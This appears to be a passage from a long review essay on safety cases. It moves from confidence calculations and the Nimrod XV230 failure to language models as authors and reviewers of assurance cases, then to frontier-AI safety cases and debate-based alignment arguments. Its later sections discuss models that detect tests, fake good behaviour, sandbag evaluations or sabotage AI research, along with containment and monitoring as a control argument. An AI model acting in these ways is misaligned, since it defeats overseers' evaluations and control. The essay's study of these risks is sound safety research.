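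Graydon and Holloway also doubted that some of the techniques could handle real safety cases. One technique needs a confidence argument of at least 51 elements for each item of evidence, so the pump's 12-element diagram would need at least 153 more. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether a critical system is safe enough to use until someone has validated them. They accept that a counterexample does not prove a technique is worse than unaided judgement, but they put the burden of proof on those who propose the technique.

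### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from using one number to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers settle the defeaters and check that the argument is sound before they calculate confidence. In the example with 21 hazards, they would reject the claim with very bad evidence, so they would never calculate a misleading score. They would also reject an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. If someone calculated confidence anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would multiply by the 0.1% confidence in the list, so confidence in safety would fall below 0.1% instead of staying at 86%.

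This deals with the extreme cases but not the moderate ones. Suppose reviewers accept 21 claims about hazards, with 0.99 confidence in 20 of them and 0.80 in the last. The equal-weight average is 0.98, although the chance that all 21 are true is at most 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby expect reviewers to look at the figures throughout the argument, so they would notice the 0.80. That is good advice, but reviewers who follow it are relying more on the individual figures than on the average.

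Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the objection about dividing up hazards by saying that sensible divisions are rarely arbitrary, and that confidence in each part would change with the division. Their own weights provide a better answer, because if analysts split a hazard with half the total weight into ten parts, those parts should share that half, which keeps the average the same. The division can change the average when analysts give every hazard equal weight, as Graydon and Holloway found in every example of an argument over hazards that stated its weights.

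The new formulas can also produce odd results. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from an automated analysis of the code to get 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient together, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone because the formula assigns zero confidence if that side-claim is false. The 89.5% makes sense as a cautious minimum but not as a best estimate.

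Graydon and Holloway's main objection was the lack of evidence, and showing that a method handles their counterexamples does not answer it. They proposed testing whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no such tests of their new formulas. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to make estimates more repeatable by replacing a panel of experts with language models. But repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate. As Graydon and Holloway note, a method that always gave the result "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

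Bloomfield and Rushby use calculations mainly to compare options, and do not think a single number can express confidence. For the pump, removing all doubt about the dose would raise the product from 0.912 to 0.92, while doing the same for air would raise it to 0.96. The makers should therefore work on the air detector first, even if their figures are only roughly right.

The numbers can also show how much depends on the argument itself being right. Suppose the pump seriously harms 1 patient in a million if its safety argument is correct and 1 in 1,000 if it isn't. With 0.912 confidence in the argument, the overall risk is:

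0.912 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.088 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/11,000

Almost all of this total comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the makers redesigned the pump so that the first figure fell to 1 in 10 million, the total would fall by only about 1%. Raising confidence in the argument to 0.95 would cut the total by more than 40%.

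## How well reviewers, proof checkers and language models find faults

The pump's safety argument is imaginary, but people have relied on real ones that were wrong. The best-known British example is the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage where the crew could not fight the fire. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old.

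### What was wrong with the Nimrod's safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for two years, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had carried out the first two phases of the safety case, the Ministry of Defence's project team had carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ had been the independent adviser.

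The hazard log listed the hot pipe as Hazard H73. Haddon-Cave's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE Systems did not properly assess the hazard and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. Army Technology reported that the team's leader said in evidence that they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

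Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but part of this one came from before the manufacturer added the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and before the RAF began flying the Nimrods much more intensively in the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

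In the pump's proof, P1 was the claim that the makers had identified every hazard, and P2 was the claim that they managed every hazard they had identified. For the hot pipe, the Nimrod's safety case failed at P2. Software could have helped if the argument had needed a reviewer's approval for each hazard, as in Rushby's method, because no prover could have derived that the aircraft was safe while H73 was open. But the project team then rated H73 as tolerable. With that rating as an axiom, the proof would have succeeded even though the aircraft was just as dangerous.

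Haddon-Cave's own remedies had little to do with logic. He complained of "paper safety", with long documents in obscure language and audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. He wanted the ministry to write its safety cases itself, keep them short and easy to understand, and call them "risk cases". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) still listed the same faults. Safety engineers now use the accident in teaching. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors has an appendix on it, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, draws on it in a chapter on common pitfalls.

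### Forty-five fallacies in three arguments

People studied the Nimrod's safety case so closely because the aircraft crashed, so it cannot show how common bad arguments are. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three arguments that they had not chosen because of an accident. They had found eight that were publicly available and picked those that outsiders could follow:

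- a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them (nine pages of GSN)
- a study of running all of that airspace as one system instead of a patchwork (two pages of GSN)
- a proposed store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay in Switzerland, meant to stay safe for ten million years (22 pages of bulleted prose)

Two of the researchers read all three separately and marked any reasoning they thought faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on 45 fallacies of seven kinds. The last three columns show how many of these fallacies each reviewer found alone and how many both found.

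| Kind of fallacy | Meaning | Total | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises are not appropriate to the claim | 16 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Omission of key evidence | Something the argument needs is missing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
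| Hasty inductive generalisation | A few cases stand in for all of them | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The premises support something else | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallacy of composition | Each part has a property, so the whole must | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | | **45** | **27** | **26** | **8** |

One claim in the first argument was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises under it stated only that someone had specified various parts of the training. The two fallacies of composition were in the study of the whole airspace, which argued that each area would be safe but did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next area.

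Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. This is partly because 15 of the "wrong reasons" were the same inference repeated, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But if that inference is counted once, 5 of the 31 fallacies were found by both, which is still about one in six.

These figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many fallacies both reviewers missed. With repeats removed, B found 12, and A found 5 of those, or 42%. If A found 42% of all the fallacies, then A's 24 came from a total of about 58, including 27 that both missed. The numbers are small, and the estimate assumes that the two worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Still, a second reviewer was clearly worth having, and a third would probably have found more.

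Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Neither reviewer was an expert on air traffic or nuclear waste, and the two airspace cases were preliminary, so specialists might have been able to fill some of the gaps at once. Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay argument the most convincing, and reviewer B found nothing wrong with it. It was the only argument they read as prose, but its authors and subject were also different, so the notation may not be why they found it more convincing.

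The researchers then drew up a checklist of 33 fallacies in eight groups for engineers with no training in logic. They planned to test whether it helps reviewers spot bad arguments, using controlled trials with students and professional engineers.

### What a proof checker would have made of them

One of the papers in Graydon's 2015 survey cites these results to show that logical fallacies are common in safety arguments and that formal checking would catch them. Graydon replies that none of the seven kinds is strictly a formal fallacy, an error visible in the form of the argument alone. He goes through them one by one. For example, a proof checker would accept this rule from an author who was using the wrong reasons:

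`code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed → meets_deadlines`

Reviewing and testing a program does not show that it runs fast enough, but a proof checker cannot detect an argument that wrongly assumes it does. Only a person who knows what the symbols stand for can object. A checker also cannot account for aircraft passing between areas unless the premises include this. Red herrings do not affect its result, because an irrelevant premise plays no part in a proof, but the checker would not stop an author from adding a rule that made the premise look relevant.

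This is strong evidence that a proof checker alone would not have caught the faults, but weaker evidence that formal fallacies are rare, because arguments in ordinary language leave many premises unstated. A reviewer who sees a bad step in such an argument will usually say that something is missing, not that the form is wrong. Formal fallacies are easier to identify once somebody has written out every premise, and nobody had done that for these three arguments.

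Translating an argument can also expose faults before any program runs. To translate the training argument, its writers would have had to state a rule that if people have specified the training, its design is valid, and they might have hesitated. But an author can get this benefit by stating the rule in English, as Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claims require.

Graydon surveyed what researchers had claimed for formal arguments and how they had supported those claims. He searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". One library returned 40,283 results for the second phrase, so where there were many results he looked only at the first 60. He narrowed the results to 72 papers by title and abstract, then to 20 by reading those 72 in full. He selected the papers alone, which matters little here because he wanted a list of the kinds of proposal rather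 than a statistic.

The oldest of the 20 papers, from 1992, describes an early program for editing safety arguments, so the idea of formalising them is about as old as GSN. Eleven proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic logic. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem for formalisation to solve. Graydon credits only Rushby with admitting that the benefit was a hypothesis that still needed testing.

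He proposed five ways to test it:

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does machine checking help reviewers? | One group looks only for informal fallacies and another for both kinds. Compare their times, and count the formal fallacies that people miss. |
| What does formalising cost? | Time volunteers as they translate an informal argument. |
| Who can still read the argument? | Compare reading speed and understanding for formal and informal versions, using managers and engineers of several kinds. |
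| Do checked patterns prevent mistakes? | Compare the errors of people who fill in a pattern by hand and review it with those of people who use a checking tool. |
| Does a prover help people judge evidence? | Measure how long assessors take and how far they agree, with and without one. |

The first would be the most informative, because if reviewers already notice nearly every formal fallacy, a prover saves them time but does not improve safety. The third relates to Haddon-Cave's complaint about obscure language, since an engineer who would have recognised a false premise might miss it in a proof that only logicians can read. Greenwell and colleagues' figures give a starting point for the last, but only for informal arguments.

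### Language models as authors

A proof checker cannot use the meaning of sentences, so it would miss the faults that Greenwell and colleagues found, which were all in the meaning. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) tried to automate the search for such faults because manual review needs expensive experts. Language models later made this kind of automation much easier to try.

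*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reviews the first experiments, which used versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 had moderate success at writing safety cases in GSN but lacked sufficient knowledge of the systems. In a 2025 comparison, Odu and colleagues judged such output "relatively good", though not good enough to certify a critical system without people.

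*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) measured the gap with data from two earlier studies. It compared 217 cases generated by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with seven that people wrote for the same kinds of system. It matched each human element with a generated one, then checked whether the links between matched elements agreed. Its score for links, F1, combines the share of the human links that the model reproduced with the share of the model's links that were right. A perfect score is 1.

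| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Human elements with a match | 99% | 75% |
| F1 for the links | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Average elements, human cases | 11.5 | 24.2 |
| Average elements, generated cases | 16.2 | 17.1 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model reproduced the content of an argument more reliably than its structure. However, the content figures are weaker than they look because the method, as printed, maximises the total similarity of the pairs without setting a minimum for any pair. In the first set, the generated cases were longer than the human ones, so the method would have paired almost every human element with a generated one, whatever it was about. In the second set, the generated cases were shorter, and the ratio of lengths (17.1 to 24.2) was 71%, close to the reported 75%. The matches may therefore mostly reflect length. If many of the pairs were wrong, the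 links between them would have disagreed even where the model's structure was sensible.

The same researchers trained a program to distinguish human-written cases from generated ones, with an F1 of about 0.94. They suggest using it to flag generated arguments for closer inspection. The earlier studies had not recorded how the generated elements connected, so GPT-4o had to add the links in a separate step, and the program may partly be detecting the effects of that step. Knowing whether an argument was generated also doesn't establish how good it is.

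### Language models as a source of doubts

A model that suggests defeaters, or reasons for doubt, only has to be right some of the time, unlike one that writes a whole safety case. One group gave a model 58 statements from the eliminative argument about CERN's collider and asked it for defeaters. Human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the defeaters the engineers had written.

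Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, doubt how much such results mean. The examples in these studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. Comparing a model's list of doubts with a human one also gives the model no credit for good doubts that the engineers missed.

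Another approach is to have experts rate the suggestions, as Viger and colleagues did in 2024 with 171 generated defeaters, some about the collider and some about a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. They gave a part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was that CERN's argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of beam. It got 2 for what and where, but 1 for why, because the explanation was only a general assumption that the monitors might fail.

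Rohlinger and colleagues later calculated how far the two experts had agreed, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of scores on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each score. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the level of agreement expected by chance gives 0.

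| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Kappa was lowest for the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters. The experts gave the same score to 42 of the 75 reasons, or 56%, but they would have agreed on 57% by chance, because both gave most of them a 2, meaning specific and reasonable. Both experts thought most of the model's reasons were good, so the result is less bleak than the kappa suggests. One gave a 2 to 55 of them and the other to 50, and each scored only one as missing or unusable. They disagreed mostly about which reasons were merely generic.

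Rohlinger and colleagues wanted to replace these judgements with a program, so they trained classifiers on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.84. Such a program will give the same answer every time, whereas two experts can disagree. But the defeaters on which experts agree are probably the easy ones, and the training data contain no information about who was right when they disagreed.

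### Language models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used language models to review safety cases. They write that people find this hard because they have to find the argument before they can criticise it, and a safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Some reviewers end up commenting mainly on the presentation.

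Yu and colleagues turned published review criteria into logical rules and put these into the instructions for four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed GSN arguments from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. All four could find and describe some real problems, but they sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not yet replace them.

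They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. None of these scores measures the share of faults that a model finds, so the results are hard to compare with those of Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers. A clearer test would be to plant known faults in an argument and count how many each reviewer catches and how many false alarms each raises.

### Can people check the suggestions?

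Graydon and Lehman of NASA surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance cases. Seven proposed using the models to generate arguments, six to generate defeaters and four to translate arguments into formal notation; some proposed more than one use. Only eight studied how well the idea worked, and some of these studies only quizzed a model about GSN, whose rules are in online manuals. Graydon and Lehman consider the tools experimental. They found no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field, because the examples were small and came from academic papers.

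One of their examples is a Google search for safety cases for PES, which safety engineers use to mean programmable electronic systems. The AI-written summary was instead about personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit" (text produced without regard for whether it is true) and conclude that people have to supervise the output.

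The usual reply is that supervised output is still useful. This works well for defeaters but less well for generated arguments. If a model read the pump's argument and suggested that fluid trapped in the casing might carry infection, an engineer could check the casing in a minute, whether or not the model understood infection. If the suggestion were wrong, the makers would lose only that minute. With a generated argument, the engineer has to find the faults in a text that was written to sound convincing.

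Graydon and Lehman object that supervising a language model is a different task from writing a safety case, and that nobody knows how well people do it. If 95 of a model's 100 suggestions are useless, the engineers may start to skim. They also argue that thinking is the hard part of a safety case, and that software that writes the text may tempt people to skip it. Bloomfield (2025) similarly suggests, in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, that people may produce good cases because they struggle. The Nimrod safety case supports this worry. The project team had outsourced much of the work to the manufacturer, and Haddon-Cave complained that the team had also "outsourced its thinking".

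This is a reason to test people and models together, and to compare them with simpler aids. Graydon and Lehman suggest giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters, which might help as much as a model. But their survey dates from May 2025, and even the later papers by Yu and by Ikhwantri and their colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show, so the scores above probably underestimate what a current model can do. Engineers now have to justify using AI on a safety case, but Bloomfield expects that burden to shift, so that they may in future have to justify leaving it out.

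The table below shows how well human reviewers, proof checkers and language models find the main types of fault. The entries for human reviewers come mostly from the cases above. Apart from the collider result, the entries for language models are judgements about what a model could do if it had the relevant documents.

| Fault | Human reviewers | Proof checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
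| The conclusion does not follow from the stated premises | May miss it, but nobody knows how often | Finds it, once the argument is in symbols | Can point it out, but may be mistaken |
| The premises are not appropriate to the claim | One marked 15 of 16 instances, the other 5 | Accepts whatever rule the author writes | Can question the rule |
| The wording is ambiguous | Both found only 2 of 10 instances | Misses it, as in the Desert Bank example | Can suggest a second meaning |
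| The parts are safe alone but not together | Both found 2 of 2 instances | Finds it only if the premises describe the interaction | Can suggest an interaction |
| A hazard or doubt is missing | CERN's experts added to the engineers' list | Misses it | Matched more than half of the engineers' doubts about the collider |
| A listed hazard is still open | Three organisations let it pass on the Nimrod | Finds it, if each hazard needs an approval | Can find it in the hazard log |
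| A risk rating or test report is wrong | Find it only if they check the source | Misses it | Can compare it with other documents, but cannot inspect the aircraft |

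## Forms of safety argument proposed for AI

The methods described so far suit the pump better than they suit a large language model. The pump's makers could write their main requirement for the dose limiter as a formula, `rate_out <= rate_max`, and prove that the program satisfies it. Nobody has a formula for "does not help anyone attack a power station", so a prover cannot check it. The model's behaviour also results from training on data, not from code that someone wrote line by line, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that even the developers do not understand the mechanism.

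People also use general-purpose models for almost anything, whereas the pump's case covers one job on one kind of ward. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model individually, and suggest that developers may have to write separate cases for particular applications.

Testing is also harder because a language model, unlike an air detector, may be able to tell when it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual or hide an ability. The calculation for the pump's 1,000 trials assumed that the trials were a random sample of conditions on the wards. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, running more tests does not make them a fair sample of real use.

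### Four parts and four kinds of argument

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary language model:

| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting and the conditions under which the case holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and large improvements to it require a new case |
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | The chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below 1 in 10 million a year |
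| Arguments | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives | The model has none of the capabilities on a list of dangerous ones |
| Evidence | Observations that support the claims | Test results, expert consultation and reports from outside testers |

Testing could not support the objective in the table, because by the rule used for the pump's trials, 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. Buhl and colleagues offer the objective's figure only as an illustration, and they expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives.

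For the "arguments" part, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system might cause one if left alone, but containment and monitoring prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
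- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the system is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. An inability argument is the easiest to make today, but it fails once the system can do the dangerous thing.

A trustworthiness argument has to show that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles to this. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, and some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may be too rare for testers to find. They suggest arguing that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were faking good behaviour while waiting for an opportunity, and then showing that it is not faking. Another approach is to examine the system's internal workings to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. They think both approaches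 will probably need fundamental research advances.

Deference does not avoid these problems, because developers would first need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, and the adviser's verdict is only as reliable as that argument.

Clymer and colleagues also propose a procedure for building the whole case, modelled on failure modes and effects analysis. Developers define the system and the decision, list the unacceptable outcomes, and justify their assumptions about the setting. They then divide the system into subsystems and assess the risk from each one alone and from their interactions. Assessing the interactions guards against the fallacy of composition, which Greenwell and colleagues found in an air traffic argument.

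### An inability argument about cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument in CAE notation. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In simplified form, one branch runs as follows:

- Claim 1: The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - *Decomposition by kind of attack.* Side-claim A: Every attack is either conventional or novel.
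  - Claim 2: The model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks.
    - Evidence: Monitoring for new attacks, a plan for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline.
  - Claim 3: The model poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks.
    - *Decomposition by risk model.* Side-claim B: The developer has chosen the right risk models.
    - Claim 4: The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
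      - *Substitution of proxy tasks.* Side-claim C: The tasks and their thresholds are adequate.
      - Claim 5: The model stays below the apprentice threshold on tasks about finding weaknesses.
        - *Decomposition by test set-up.* Side-claim D: The set-ups cover the ways an attacker could use the model.
        - Claim 6: The model stays below the threshold in an automated test with human oversight.
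          - *Substitution of the test result.* Side-claim E: The testers drew out the model's full ability.
          - Evidence: The test results.

A *risk model* combines an attacker, a method and a target, as in Claim 4. The *proxy tasks* are puzzles in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them. The full template has a matching branch for exploiting weaknesses.

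Suppose non-experts solve 5 of 50 puzzles alone, apprentices solve 20, and non-experts using the model solve 12. The model more than doubles the non-experts' score, but Claim 4 still holds because 12 is below 20. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template measures skill and must be extended to cover increases in the size or frequency of attacks.

Only the first step is deductive. Each of the others could fail even if the claims or evidence below it were right:

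| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| From risk models to conventional attacks | The model helps a kind of attacker that nobody considered |
| From proxy tasks to a risk model | The model fails the puzzles but helps with real systems |
| From test set-ups to proxy tasks | An attacker combines the model with software that the testers did not try |
| From a test result to the model's ability | Better prompts or further training would have raised the score, or the model held back |

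Goemans and colleagues leave side-claim A without evidence because it is true by logic. But "novel" then includes every attack that nobody has thought of, so Claim 2 becomes the uncertain one. The evidence for Claim 2 is mostly plans for responding to a new attack. These plans could limit the damage, but they do not show that the risk is acceptable when the developer releases the model.

Feakins and colleagues object that this evidence is attached directly to the claim, with no argument connecting them. CAE lets authors omit an obvious argument, but this one is not obvious. It would need a side-claim that the developer will notice a new attack and stop it before it does serious harm. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that the developer will fail to do this as a defeater. The developer also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

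Side-claim B rests on the assumption that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. The template therefore calls for tests of at least the "easiest" risk models. The assumption is reasonable for human hackers, who usually learn basic skills first. But AI systems can be much better at some difficult tasks than at some easy ones, so developers should support the assumption with tests on harder tasks.

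For side-claim C, experts or experiments have to show that puzzle scores predict success against real targets. Developers who want to release a model have an incentive to pick puzzles it does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.

Side-claim E covers both careless testing and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The proposed defence is to train the model on examples of successful solutions and test it again. If the score stays low, the model probably lacks the ability, though the examples may have been poor. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but developers need to reassess this for each new model.

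They also assume, without evidence, that carelessness and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. They could make this true by definition, as they did with side-claim A, if they used "careless testing" to mean every cause other than sandbagging, but someone would then have to rule out all those causes.

The template still shows well what a test result has to support, but it can no longer support a favourable conclusion about every model. Claude found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries during the verification project described earlier, so a leading model would probably score above the apprentice threshold.

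### Proof against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that give mathematics a much larger role. Each has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of a violation.

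For example, suppose the pump's makers let a trained neural network choose the dose, which the pump gives once an hour. Let x be the milligrams of drug in the patient's body just after a dose, and u the next dose:

- **World model:** the body removes at least 10% of the drug each hour, so the next value of x is at most 0.9x + u.
- **Specification:** x never exceeds 100.
- **Safeguard:** a simple program reduces any dose above 10 milligrams to 10.

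If x is at most 100 now, its next value is at most 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100. A patient who starts at or below the limit therefore stays there, whatever the network outputs. A verifier can check this without examining the network.

The proof assumes that the safeguard works, that 100 milligrams is safe, and that every patient removes at least 10% an hour. If a patient with damaged kidneys removes only 5%, repeated doses of 10 milligrams will push the level towards 200 milligrams. The makers could use a more cautious figure in the world model, but would have to lower the maximum dose for everyone.

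Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, since people have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for modest software. The dose example avoids that difficulty because the proof does not depend on what the network does. But this approach works only because the network has a single output, which a simple program can limit. A chatbot's makers would need a world model that covers what readers might do with its answers, and a specification that separates useful security advice from help with an attack. Machine-checked proofs have become much easier to produce, but this helps only with the verifier.

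Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system, and where the model is uncertain, it should allow for more possibilities than will occur. This is a good reply for a pump or a power grid, but for a general-purpose assistant, a world model that allowed for everything readers might do would probably rule out most useful answers.

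### A theorem about training by debate

Another proposal uses mathematics to study AI training. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested training two AI systems to debate a question in front of a human judge. One defends an answer by dividing it into smaller claims, and the other picks a claim to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. Irving and colleagues hope that honest answers will win, so that training rewards honesty even on questions people cannot judge directly.

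A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, though it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. But finding a factor could be infeasible for any computer, so he cannot say which range to dispute.

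*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice must then say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden one false claim among ten and cannot find it herself, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever estimate she challenges, she gains little because it is close to the truth.

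The new rules work only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend too much on any small part of the evidence. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, 17 of those must be errors to reverse the majority, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

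When a conclusion needs every sub-claim to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims. This is the same calculation as adding up the doubts about the pump's three claims. Many safety arguments have this form, including any that must address every hazard, so they would be poor subjects for such a debate.

#### The safety case built on it

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out how a developer could use such a theorem. In their hypothetical example, an AI system does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then hands over a paper. The developers check the paper with repeated debates and reset the data centre.

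The case has four main claims:

| Claim | What mathematics can contribute | What people must assume or show by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | A proof that good play does not need unlimited computing power | Training finds that way of playing, and the system does not hold back |
| A system that plays well is mostly right | A limit on its error rate | Human judges are reliable, and stable arguments exist for the questions that matter |
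| The error rate stays low in use | Known results about continued training | The developers keep training the system on its real work, often enough |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of the expected number of bad actions | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs cannot coordinate |

The theorem concerns an equilibrium, in which Alice has chosen the best strategy for herself, given that Bob will respond as well as he can. If the debate has d levels, and Alice can find stable arguments and answer their sub-claims correctly for nearly all questions, then:

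probability that Alice's answer is correct > 1 − 5ε

"Nearly all" is a strict requirement here, because each of the two conditions may fail for at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if each condition fails for at most about 1 question in 410,000. The extra computing that the theorem allows Bob also grows with the square of ρ^(d+1)/ε. These are worst-case limits, so real systems may do much better, but the theorem does not show that they will.

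When Buhl and colleagues published their sketch, the theorem was still "forthcoming". Its first version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported the error in a revision dated July 2026, which gave a corrected definition and proof. A safety case that had cited the first version would have needed correcting too.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved the result. Under its rules, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose one of her sub-claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If ρ is 4 at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer, so 5,000 debates would expose it more than 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 sub-claims at all five levels, checking everything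 would mean checking about 9.5 billion sub-claims. The paper also proves that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not analyse.

Their guarantee applies to each question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. This matters for the fourth claim in the table, because an average error rate of 1% could mean 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is sabotage. Continued training is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if the debates expose the bad actions and the retraining happens in time.

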